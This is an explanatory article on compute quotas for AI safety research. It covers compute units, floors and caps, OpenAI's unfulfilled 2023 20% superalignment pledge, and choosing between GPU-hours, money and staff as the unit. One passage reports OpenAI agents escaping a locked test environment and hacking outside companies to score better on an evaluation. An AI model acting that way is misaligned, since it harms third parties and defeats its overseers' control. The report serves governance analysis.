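# Compute quotas for AI safety and beneficial research

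## What a compute quota is

A compute quota is a rule that reserves a stated amount or share of computing power for one kind of work, or limits how much another kind may use. In AI, such rules would mostly protect safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and sometimes other research of public benefit, such as medicine. They would limit capability research, which makes AI models more capable. So far there have been one company's pledge, a bill in California and a series of proposals, most of them from the second half of 2026.

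### Compute, GPU-hours and FLOP

Compute is the processing power of AI chips, which developers use to train, test and run their models. Most of these chips are Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. They differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, usually Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, up from around 400,000 a year earlier.

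A GPU-hour is one chip allotted to a job, or running it, for one hour, so a thousand chips working for a day provide 24,000 GPU-hours. The term is also used for chips that are not GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's chips provided roughly 41 million H100-equivalent hours a day. A quota divides up a daily total like this.

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, counts the additions and multiplications a chip performs, while GPU-hours measure time. A chip waiting for data uses GPU-hours but performs almost no FLOP, and a newer chip performs more FLOP in the same hour. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps half that on a well-run training job.

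Existing rules mostly use FLOP, but for a different purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) examines the American and European thresholds, which attach duties to a model once its training passes a certain number of operations. The EU's AI Act sets that number at 10^25. At half of peak speed, this is about 5.6 million H100-hours, which OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in under three and a half hours. A threshold therefore applies to individual models and does not determine how a lab uses its compute for the rest of the year.

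It also misses progress that comes from elsewhere. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that rules centred on the model become less effective as more of the gains come from improvements that do not depend on a better base model. A quota on all research compute would at least cover the chips used for such improvements, but it would have little effect on those that need hardly any chips.

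### What a lab's chips do

Several kinds of work compete for the same hardware. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed scheme for sorting them. It proposes that each lab log its GPU-hours by type of work and publish the shares. Dean and Larsen are researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The figures in their sample disclosure are illustrative and don't come from any lab.

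| Use | What the chips do | Share in the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Experiments on algorithms and data, making and filtering data, training more capable models | 64% |
| Research with little effect on capability | Safety research and other work that does not make models much more able | 4% |
| External inference | Running models for customers, through apps or programming interfaces | 21%, including 2 points whose output goes back into training |
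| Monitoring | Classifiers that check customers' use for misuse | 4% |
| Idle | Spares, downtime, new racks not yet in service | 7% |

Internal inference, which means running models for the lab's own purposes, has no row of its own. It includes coding agents, safety evaluations and the practice attempts a model learns from in reinforcement learning. Dean and Larsen classify each use by its purpose. A model writing training code counts as capability research, but the same model on the same chip may count as safety work an hour later. Classifying by purpose causes much of the trouble with quotas, because internal inference looks the same from the outside whatever it is for.

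A lab cannot quickly buy enough compute for every use, so unless it has idle chips, any GPU-hour it gives to safety research comes out of another use. Epoch AI reports tight supply and a rise of about 30 percent in GPU-hour prices during 2026.

A quota set as a percentage of a lab's compute also needs a definition of that compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from cloud companies, while Google owns millions but uses many of them for cloud customers and recommendation systems. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI therefore counts the chips each developer uses for research and inference, whoever owns them. A quota needs to count chips the same way, because one that counted only owned chips would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

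### Kinds of quota

A quota can be a floor, which sets the least compute that a kind of work must receive, or a cap, which sets the most it may use. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a floor under which a lab would give a quarter of its compute to safety once its models reached a set score on a capability index. Dean and Larsen's second illustration is a cap, with capability research falling from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent (both figures include the customer traffic that feeds back into training). Floors for other work can also limit capability research. *How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) suggests floors for customers and for published safety research that would together leave 5 percent of compute for capability research. It also notes that a floor of 100 percent for customers would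 amount to a pause.

A quota's size can be an absolute amount, such as a million GPU-hours a month, or a share, such as a fifth of all the compute a lab uses. The choice matters because total compute grows so fast. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an absolute floor equal to 20 percent of a lab's compute today would equal 5 percent in a year. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to safety research had this weakness, since it promised 20 percent of the compute secured up to that date. A share grows with the total, so a cap set as a share slows the growth of the capped work but doesn't stop it. If a lab cut capability research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent while its total compute quadrupled over a year, that research would still end the year with more computing power than it had before the cut.

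A quota can be voluntary, as OpenAI's pledge was, or imposed by law. The clearest attempt at a legal quota is California's SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe and support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and they also advised one of its sponsors. From April 2027, the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may use for frontier research and development, and from July a state office could set a minimum for safety. The bill does not yet give the percentage for the cap.

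Finally, a quota may bind one lab or all of them. OpenAI's pledge bound only OpenAI, whereas the AI Futures Project wants a rule for every frontier company in the United States. Even a rule for all the leading labs would not cover all the chips. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. That leaves plenty of hardware that outside firms could use to do research for a lab.

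A quota restricts how much compute a lab's AI research gets. A related rule, the deployment lag, lets the lab use only models of at least a certain age for that research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two.

### Why regulators look to compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) set out what became the standard case for governing AI through its chips. It compared compute with the other inputs to AI. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard for a government to control because they are easy to copy and share. Chips are physical objects and, according to the paper, have four useful properties.

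AI chips are detectable because training a large model often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. They are excludable because whoever controls the hardware can keep others from using it. They are quantifiable because people can count chips and measure, report and check what they do. Their supply chain is also very concentrated. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from a scientific advisory board, reports that one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. Design is nearly as concentrated. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites figures from Stanford's AI Index in which chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon made up 96 percent of global computing capacity in late 2025.

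Sastry and colleagues conclude from these properties that a government could see who is building what, enforce rules, and steer the allocation of compute. Quotas belong under allocation. The paper's illustrations of allocation include favouring beneficial kinds of AI development and changing the overall pace of progress, but the co-authors differed widely over which of these, if any, would be desirable. They also warned that careless compute rules could threaten privacy, expose commercial secrets and concentrate power.

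The argument carries over only partly to a quota inside a lab, because the four properties belong to chips and a quota depends on what the chips are used for. Sales records from a handful of suppliers could help a regulator check a lab's total compute, but they don't show whether a given GPU-hour went to safety research. The United Nations brief lists the allocation of compute among what inspectors could verify now or soon, but "allocation" there refers to the split between training and inference, which is much coarser than the split between safety and capability.

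### The letter of July 2026

For two years this was discussed mainly in policy papers. Then, on July 28, 2026, staff of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worried mainly about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them.

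The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing, in case it becomes necessary. They did not propose a quota or ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that the signers went to the government because a lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, and the labs want a neutral party that can hold all of them to the same rules and check that they comply.

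The worry had become concrete a week earlier, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score better on an evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and later that the industry "may have to pace the rate of AI development".

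The letter left open the choice of tools, and compute allocation quickly became one of the main answers. The AI Futures Project published its floors about a week after the letter. In November, Lifland argued in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that labs should begin by publishing audited figures on their compute use, because almost any limit on AI research can be evaded with unmonitored chips. Dean and Larsen's accounting scheme followed within days. The same month, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including pacing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), but rejected a full stop to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable.

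### Two aims

People who favour quotas want two different things from them: more safety work and slower capability progress. One can be had without the other.

If the lab in Dean and Larsen's first illustration had to raise its low-capability research from 4 percent of compute to 14, with all of the increase going to safety, it could take the ten percentage points from the compute that serves customers. Capability research would then keep its 64 percent, and new models would arrive about when they would have anyway. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) presents an economic model of this choice and also finds that safety compute taken from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. If a regulator instead capped capability research at 20 percent, the lab could use all the freed compute to serve more customers. Progress would then slow and revenue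 might well rise, but safety research would gain no compute.

Most proposals try to do both. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that capability gains should slow so that risk prevention has time to keep up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, is more flexible about where the resources go. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the think tank would direct compute and talent either to spreading the use of existing AI or to making further AI research safer.

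The two aims differ most over spillover, the capability gain that a lab gets from work counted as safety research. Someone who mainly wants more safety research can accept a good deal of it if the research is sound, but for someone who mainly wants delay, any spillover undermines the cap.

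## What happened to OpenAI's 20 percent compute pledge

OpenAI is the only leading lab that has publicly promised a compute floor. It made the pledge in 2023, three years before the letter on pacing. The team associated with the pledge was gone within eleven months, and people inside and outside the company still disagree about what OpenAI had promised.

### The announcement of July 2023

On July 5, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced the pledge and plans for a new team. The company used "superalignment" to mean ensuring that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

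The post contains two versions of the pledge. Just after introducing the team, OpenAI says it is "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort", which suggests that the new team will get the compute. Further down, OpenAI dedicates the same 20 percent "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and says it expects many teams to contribute. This version commits the compute to the problem, regardless of who works on it, and doesn't specify how quickly OpenAI will provide it.

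Compute mattered so much because the team planned to build an automated researcher roughly as good as a human one, then run it at great scale to work on aligning still smarter systems. Leike expected the team to have about 30 people by the end of the year and probably never more than 100, since most of its growth would come from AI researchers running on chips.

In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked why the figure was 20 percent rather than 5 or 80. Leike answered that it had to be large enough to show that OpenAI was serious, but not so large that the company could no longer train frontier models. He said the team didn't know how much compute its research would need and still had a lot to learn about using it wisely.

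Leike also explained that "secured to date", the base for the 20 percent, meant all the compute OpenAI could already use plus all it had ordered. When Filan asked whether the team would keep the same share as new chips arrived, Leike did not promise that it would. He said only that it depended on how things went and that a team with a good plan could probably get more.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, passed on a sceptical listener's similar worry that 20 percent of today's compute might look small in a few years. Leike replied that people should compare the pledge with earlier investment in alignment, which it exceeded many times over, rather than with spending on capabilities. He added that the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team".

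The main qualifications were public within a month of the announcement, but they were easy to miss. In his introduction to the interview, Wiblin leaves them out and refers to 20 percent of OpenAI's computational resources going to the Superalignment project.

### Refused requests and resignations

In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20 percent, citing half a dozen people familiar with its work. OpenAI divided its compute through a budget that it revised every quarter. Between revisions, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known internally as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said that the team's regular budget was far less than 20 percent and that senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests.

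If that account is right, the pledge never became a fixed line in the budget. The team had to argue for its chips every quarter, and it needed a senior ally to do that. Sutskever was that ally, but in November 2023 he voted with other board members to fire Altman as chief executive. Altman soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said access to compute got worse after this. Another said it had been a problem from the beginning.

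The team did publish some research, including experiments released in December 2023 in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Sutskever's departure became public in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. On May 17, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported Leike's reasons in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 members, and moved the remaining members to other parts of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike by describing a different approach to safety, with much more weight on testing the models then in development and less on theories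 about future ones, a change of priorities for which the pledge had no provision.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people close to a disappointed team may not be neutral. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike's public statement supports the claim of a shortage but includes no numbers. Still, all of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got far less than 20 percent, and OpenAI's later defence was about what the pledge meant, not how much compute the team received. It seems very likely that the team received far less than was pledged, but the size of the shortfall is harder to establish because OpenAI published no record of the GPU-hours the team used.

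### OpenAI's answer to the senators

In July 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it planned to honour the commitment (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). They asked the company to describe its steps if the answer was yes, and to state the actual percentage if the answer was no. Unfortunately, this meant OpenAI could answer yes without giving the percentage.

BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024) reported that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the senators that the company would keep its promise over multiple years. In the letter, Kwon described a commitment of at least 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" by July 2023, and said it had always applied to safety efforts across the company. His answer on the pledge gave no percentage for the past year and no schedule for the years ahead.

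Altman gave a looser version on social media the next day. In the post, reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024), he promised at least 20 percent of "the computing resources" to safety efforts across the entire company. He left out the word "secured", so his promise, read literally, is a share of whatever computing resources OpenAI has at the time, which would be much larger than what Kwon promised.

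OpenAI had a fair point that the compute was not pledged to a single team. The longer version of the pledge mentioned many teams, and Leike had told Wiblin the same thing in 2023, before the dispute. But in its reply OpenAI also widened the pledge's purpose from aligning superintelligence to all safety efforts. The 2023 announcement had described the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work, so the wider pledge let OpenAI count work it would have done anyway.

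In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 20 percent pledge is a coincidence. A 20 percent overhead makes up one sixth, or about 17 percent, of a job's new total compute. If OpenAI ran such monitoring on all its work and counted it as a safety effort, it would nearly fill a quota of 20 percent of total compute without funding any research on superintelligence.

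### A fixed amount in a growing fleet

One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the pledge meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or perhaps 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The readings diverge quickly as the total grows. Suppose that OpenAI's compute triples every year from 2023. An amount equal to 20 percent of the 2023 fleet would be 20 percent of the total in the first year, about 6.7 percent in the second, 2.2 percent in the third and 0.7 percent in the fourth. The table compares this with the other readings, including the share of the current fleet that many people thought OpenAI had pledged. The last row assumes that OpenAI provides 1 percent of the 2023 fleet in each of the first three years and 17 percent in the fourth.

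| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the current fleet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, held every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, spread evenly at 5% a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 20% of the 2023 fleet, mostly in the last year | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

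Safety research gets forty times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous. Delay also makes the promise easier to keep. In the last row, OpenAI saves most of the pledged compute for the fourth year, when that portion is well under 1 percent of the compute it has.

OpenAI's compute roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, by the company's chief financial officer (Friar, 2026), puts it at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Twenty percent of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, which was 6.7 percent of the total in 2024 and 2.1 percent in 2025. On the evenly spread reading, OpenAI owed a total of one year's use of those 0.04 gigawatts, which its whole 2025 fleet could have supplied in about eight days.

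These figures measure electrical power, and newer chips do more work per watt. If OpenAI had set aside particular chips in 2023 and kept them for safety, their share of its total operations would have fallen faster than their share of its electrical power. Epoch AI estimates that processing power grows fourfold each year. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 fleet would make up 0.3 percent of total processing power by the fourth year, compared with 0.7 percent when measured by electrical power.

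However, Leike included purchase orders in the base, so the pledge covered more than the chips running in July 2023. If the orders had accounted for all the growth up to the end of 2024, for instance, the base would have been 0.6 gigawatts and the safety share 0.12 gigawatts, or 6.3 percent of the 2025 total. OpenAI has not said how large its orders were, so outsiders can't calculate the amount it promised, even with the company's own growth figures.

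The four-year pledge runs until July 2027. On the narrowest reading, OpenAI may already have met it, or may still meet it with a small share of its current chips. Neither would have helped the Superalignment team, which needed the compute in 2023 and 2024.

### What a checkable commitment must state

Most of the dispute is about terms that OpenAI could have set out in a page. The table compares the 2023 wording with the kind of terms that would have let an outsider, or the team itself, check whether the company was keeping its pledge.

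| Item | What OpenAI said in 2023 | What a checkable commitment must state |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Compute "secured to date"; Leike later included orders | Which chips count, including rented and ordered ones, on what date, and whether the base is all compute or only research compute |
| Amount | 20% of that base | A share of the current total, or a fixed amount with a rule for raising it as the total grows |
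| Unit | "Compute" | A unit that stays comparable as chips improve, such as H100-equivalent hours |
| Period | "Over the next four years" | The amount due in each quarter, and whether unused compute carries over |
| Eligible work | The alignment of superintelligence; in 2024, all safety efforts | Which projects count, and whether monitoring and work the lab already does are among them |
| Recipient | "This effort", with many teams expected to contribute | Who may draw on the compute, who can refuse a request, and where the compute goes if a team closes |
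| Check | Nothing | Who reports the hours used, how often, and who outside the lab verifies them |
| Shortfall | Nothing | When the lab must make up missing hours, and what happens if it doesn't |

A quarterly schedule would have helped the team most. OpenAI already revised its compute budget every three months, so a quarterly minimum would have fitted its normal planning, and a shortfall would have been visible by the autumn of 2023. With only a four-year total, the managers who refused the team's requests could always say the compute would come later.

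The terms on eligible work and recipients conflict slightly. A pledge tied to one team is easy to check, but it fails when the company reorganises, as OpenAI did in May 2024. Pledging compute to safety work in general avoids that problem but makes it much easier for the company to count loosely related work. One solution is to define the work narrowly and let any team do it. The longer version of OpenAI's pledge did roughly this before the company broadened it in its reply to the senators.

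If the terms had been precise, OpenAI could still have withdrawn its voluntary pledge instead of providing the compute, but it would have had to do so openly. The main consequences OpenAI actually faced were resignations and bad publicity, which came only after the team had gone without the compute for ten months.

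## Choosing the unit: GPU-hours, money or staff

A quota can be set in GPU-hours, money or staff, and the same safety work can look several times larger or smaller depending on the unit. For example, OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it, but its main complaint was a lack of chips, which headcount doesn't measure.

A hypothetical lab employs 1,000 researchers at $150,000 each per quarter and uses 100 million GPU-hours at $2 each. Its safety teams have 200 of the researchers and 5 million of the GPU-hours.

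| Unit | Whole lab, per quarter | Safety teams | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,000 researchers | 200 researchers | 20% |
| GPU-hours | 100 million | 5 million | 5% |
| Money, at $2 an hour | $350 million | $40 million | 11.4% |
| Money, at $4 an hour | $550 million | $50 million | 9.1% |

Safety's share of spending is an average of its staff share and its GPU-hour share, weighted by what the lab spends on people and on chips. When the price of a GPU-hour doubles, chips make up more of the budget and the average moves towards the GPU-hour share of 5 percent. A lab that had met a promise to spend 10 percent of its research budget on safety would then break it the next quarter, even though no project had gained or lost any GPU-hours.

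The money share also doesn't show how much compute each person has. Each safety researcher has 25,000 GPU-hours a quarter, enough to run about 11 chips continuously, while each person outside the safety teams has nearly 119,000, enough for about 54.

### Money

A quota set in money covers everything a research team uses, including salaries, chips, human-written data and access to other companies' models. Spending data is also easy to collect, because companies already record research spending for budgets and taxes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how far AI is taking over AI research. It rates compute's share of research spending as highly feasible to report and less commercially sensitive than a breakdown of how a lab uses its compute.

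Money is sometimes the only unit a developer can measure. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of a developer that buys answers from another company's model. The developer may not know how much compute the answers took, but it knows how much it paid for them.

But chip prices change, and there is no single price to use. In mid-October 2026, an index of transactions put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The hypothetical lab's safety share would be 10.3 percent at the lower price and 9.5 percent at the higher one. A tax on compute would lower the share, as a price rise does.

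Even a single lab can pay different prices for similar chips. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to 钛媒体's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), a Chinese news brief on the company's filings. That included $5 billion for short-term compute, which cost much more than similar compute under multi-year agreements. Suppose half of the invented lab's hours cost $1.50 and half cost $2.50. Safety's share of the budget would then be 10.7 percent if the accountants assigned it the $1.50 hours and 12.1 percent if they assigned it the $2.50 hours.

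Accounting rules matter at least as much. A lab that buys its own chips spreads the purchase price over the years it expects to use them, so a $30,000 chip costs $1.14 an hour over three years but 57 cents over six, before electricity and buildings. Staff costs also depend on whether the lab counts stock, since AI companies give their staff a lot of it. Epoch AI includes stock in its breakdown of AI companies' spending, but it could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other spending. If salary made up 40 percent of pay at the invented lab and the lab left out the stock, the safety share would fall from 11.4 percent to 8.5 percent.

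A lab can also choose which costs belong to a project. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that its V3 model cost less than $6 million to develop. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose output DeepSeek used to train V3. More generally, Denain and Wu point out that the final training run comes after a long series of experiments, data generation and unreleased models. A safety quota set as a percentage of "the cost of training" would therefore be much smaller than the same percentage of research spending.

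As labs grow, safety's share of spending should move closer to its share of GPU-hours. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026). If the invented lab used ten times as many GPU-hours with the same staff, and safety kept its 5 percent of them, safety's share of spending would fall to 6 percent. A money quota would then be roughly the same as a compute quota, except that price changes would also affect it.

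### Staff

Headcount is the simplest of the three units, and it is the right one for some questions, such as whether people can still review a lab's research. Chan and colleagues point out that a lab with fewer human researchers has fewer people to check what its AI systems produce. A regulator concerned about this should ask how many researchers the lab has and how they spend their time.

However, outsiders often can't tell who counts as a researcher. For *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) needed staff numbers for four AI companies but found only totals that combined researchers and engineers with operations and product staff. They had to assume that the ratio between the groups stayed constant.

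AI agents create a bigger problem, because they do research without appearing on the payroll. Whitfill and Wu describe a lab's total research labour, once AI can do a researcher's job, with a short formula:

labour = people + (quality of algorithms × compute for running AI) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher

Suppose one agent can do the work of one researcher and needs one chip for the whole quarter, or about 2,190 GPU-hours. If every team in the invented lab spends a fifth of its GPU-hours on agents, the safety teams can run about 460 agents and the rest of the lab about 8,700. Safety still has 20 percent of the staff, but only 6.5 percent of the labour when people and agents are counted together.

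AI agents can't yet match a researcher at every task, and people disagree about how much today's agents add. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos Preview model appeared to claim that AI had made its staff four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, giving a low-confidence guess of about 1.55 times. The hypothetical lab's 1,000 researchers could be doing the work of 1,550 people or 4,000, and the split of that work between safety and capability could differ from the split on the payroll by just as much.

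Automation also makes headcount hard to predict. Chan and colleagues think it could fall, because a few people with good AI tools can do the work of many. It could also rise for a while, because the tasks that AI still can't do become more valuable. A lab could meet a minimum for safety staff by hiring more safety researchers while nearly all its AI agents worked on capability research.

### GPU-hours

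GPU-hours measure what research teams inside a lab compete for. A quota set in GPU-hours stays the same when chip prices change. It covers a team's experiments and also the growing part of its labour done by AI agents, which use chips whether they are designing an experiment or writing code.

A quota set in GPU-hours doesn't count the staff who decide what to run. If a lab doubled its safety teams' GPU-hours without hiring anyone, it might use some of the extra compute on badly chosen experiments and still meet its quota.

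GPU-hours also leave out most data. Casper and colleagues note that machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of compute, whereas human-written data is expensive and takes none. A lab whose capability research had reached a cap in GPU-hours could therefore pay people to write training data. Their paper recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute so that a developer can't avoid regulation by substituting one for the other. It deals with legal thresholds for individual models, but the same reasoning applies to a cap on research.

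A count of GPU-hours also leaves out which AI model a team may use. In Gan's scenario, research on the same compute goes ten times as fast with the most capable model as with the first one. If a lab gave its newest model to the capability teams and last year's to the safety teams, equal GPU-hours would produce very unequal amounts of research.

The total can also fall for good reasons. Chan and colleagues mention that better methods may let a team do the same work with less compute. If the floor is an absolute amount, a safety team that became more efficient would have to find new uses for its hours or fall short. GPU-hours from different chips also need converting before anyone can add them up.

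### Why a budget in dollars does not secure chips

Companies usually ration resources by giving each team a budget. This works when suppliers can deliver what the team wants before the budget runs out, which is often not the case for AI chips.

Suppose the invented lab gives its safety teams another $10 million, the price of 5 million GPU-hours. The lab's teams are already using all 100 million hours this quarter, and none of them has to give any up just because the safety teams have more money. If managers then raised every team's budget to avoid disputes, the lab would still have the same number of hours.

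Compute is in short supply. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, customers and internal use, and says demand has historically exceeded capacity, according to Gan. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens, the units of text that models process, appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Labs also buy far in advance. Anthropic had $895.4 billion in purchase and lease commitments by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

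Still, Anthropic's $5 billion of short-term compute shows that a rich lab can get some chips quickly if it pays extra. That may get harder. Epoch AI expects that the top labs may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, after which their compute could grow only about as fast as chip production. A quota set in money works better over several years, when the money can pay for new factories and data centres. A safety team that needs chips soon needs GPU-hours or priority over other teams.

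Instead of dollars, a lab could give each team credits that only buy compute, and adjust the internal price of a GPU-hour until requests matched the available hours. An hour might cost 1.5 credits in a busy week before a major release and half a credit in a quiet week. Researchers would have a reason to drop weak experiments and postpone work that can wait. With 5 million credits, the safety teams could buy 10 million hours if all their work could wait for quiet weeks, but only 3.3 million if it all had to run in busy ones.

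A price of this kind would also show what a quota costs. When chips are short, the rental price understates the cost of an hour. If the invented lab pays $2 for an hour that could earn $6 from customers, it gives up $6 by using the hour for research. Gan's model similarly measures cost by the value of the services that customers lose when safety research takes their compute. As the quota grows, customers have less compute left and value the next hour more, so the cost per hour rises. One price for the whole lab would be a simplification, though, since some chips suit training much better than serving customers.

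Setting an internal price for compute doesn't settle how much safety research should get, because the lab still has to decide who receives the credits. If managers can issue more credits to capability teams mid-quarter, the price goes up and the safety teams' credits buy less. A floor should therefore guarantee safety teams a number of hours or a fixed share of all credits. The lab would also have to stop safety teams from selling their hours to capability teams, or a short-staffed safety team might trade away the compute the quota was meant to protect.

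### How labour and compute combine

How much compute a team needs depends on how well compute can replace people. In one simple model, the rate of research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by 46 percent, doubling compute alone by 37 percent, and doubling both by 100 percent.

The formula comes from Greenblatt and became part of a dispute in November 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic from the inside. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research.

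In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) replied that METR gave AI too much credit by attributing 80 percent of the acceleration to it. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, they would have more ideas to test, and the company would have a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. In the formula, labour contributes 55 percent of the resulting gain (on a logarithmic scale) and compute contributes 45 percent. AI's share of the acceleration would then be 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or 44 percent. Tadepalli puts it at under half, adds that the result does not depend on this exact formula, and concludes that it favours rules that restrict research compute.

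The argument holds only if extra compute is available at a fairly steady price. If each doubling of research compute also doubled the price of the next hour, a lab that valued every gain in progress equally would respond to a doubling of labour with only about 28 percent more compute, and labour would account for over three quarters of the gain. Because chips are scarce, Anthropic's situation was probably between these two cases. Outsiders have little evidence to check this against, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

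The formula also gives a rough idea of what a cap would do. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capability research falls from 66 percent of a lab's compute to 20 percent. If labour stayed the same, research would continue at 58 percent of its earlier speed. Speed falls less than compute because people can still choose their experiments more carefully. But if AI agents on the same capped chips did all the labour, both inputs would fall and speed would drop to 30 percent of its earlier level. A cap in GPU-hours therefore has more effect as AI takes over more of the research.

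### How sure the exponents are

Greenblatt's exponents are a judgement. He considers 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse, and says the difference matters a lot. Across that range, the cap just described would leave research at 43 to 70 percent of its earlier speed. He also limits the formula to changes of less than about thirtyfold. He uses "labour" to mean the same people working faster, which he considers much more useful than hiring more people, so doubling a team's headcount would add less than 46 percent to its research speed.

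Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labs can replace one input with the other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A value above 1 means that the inputs replace each other easily, and a value near 0 means that more of one is almost useless without more of the other. Greenblatt's formula assumes a value of exactly 1.

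Whitfill and Wu got two opposite answers. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which suggests that compute replaces labour easily. But models also grew, and a lab may need experiments close to the size of its best model. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a lab could afford, they got −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and suggests that compute barely replaces labour.

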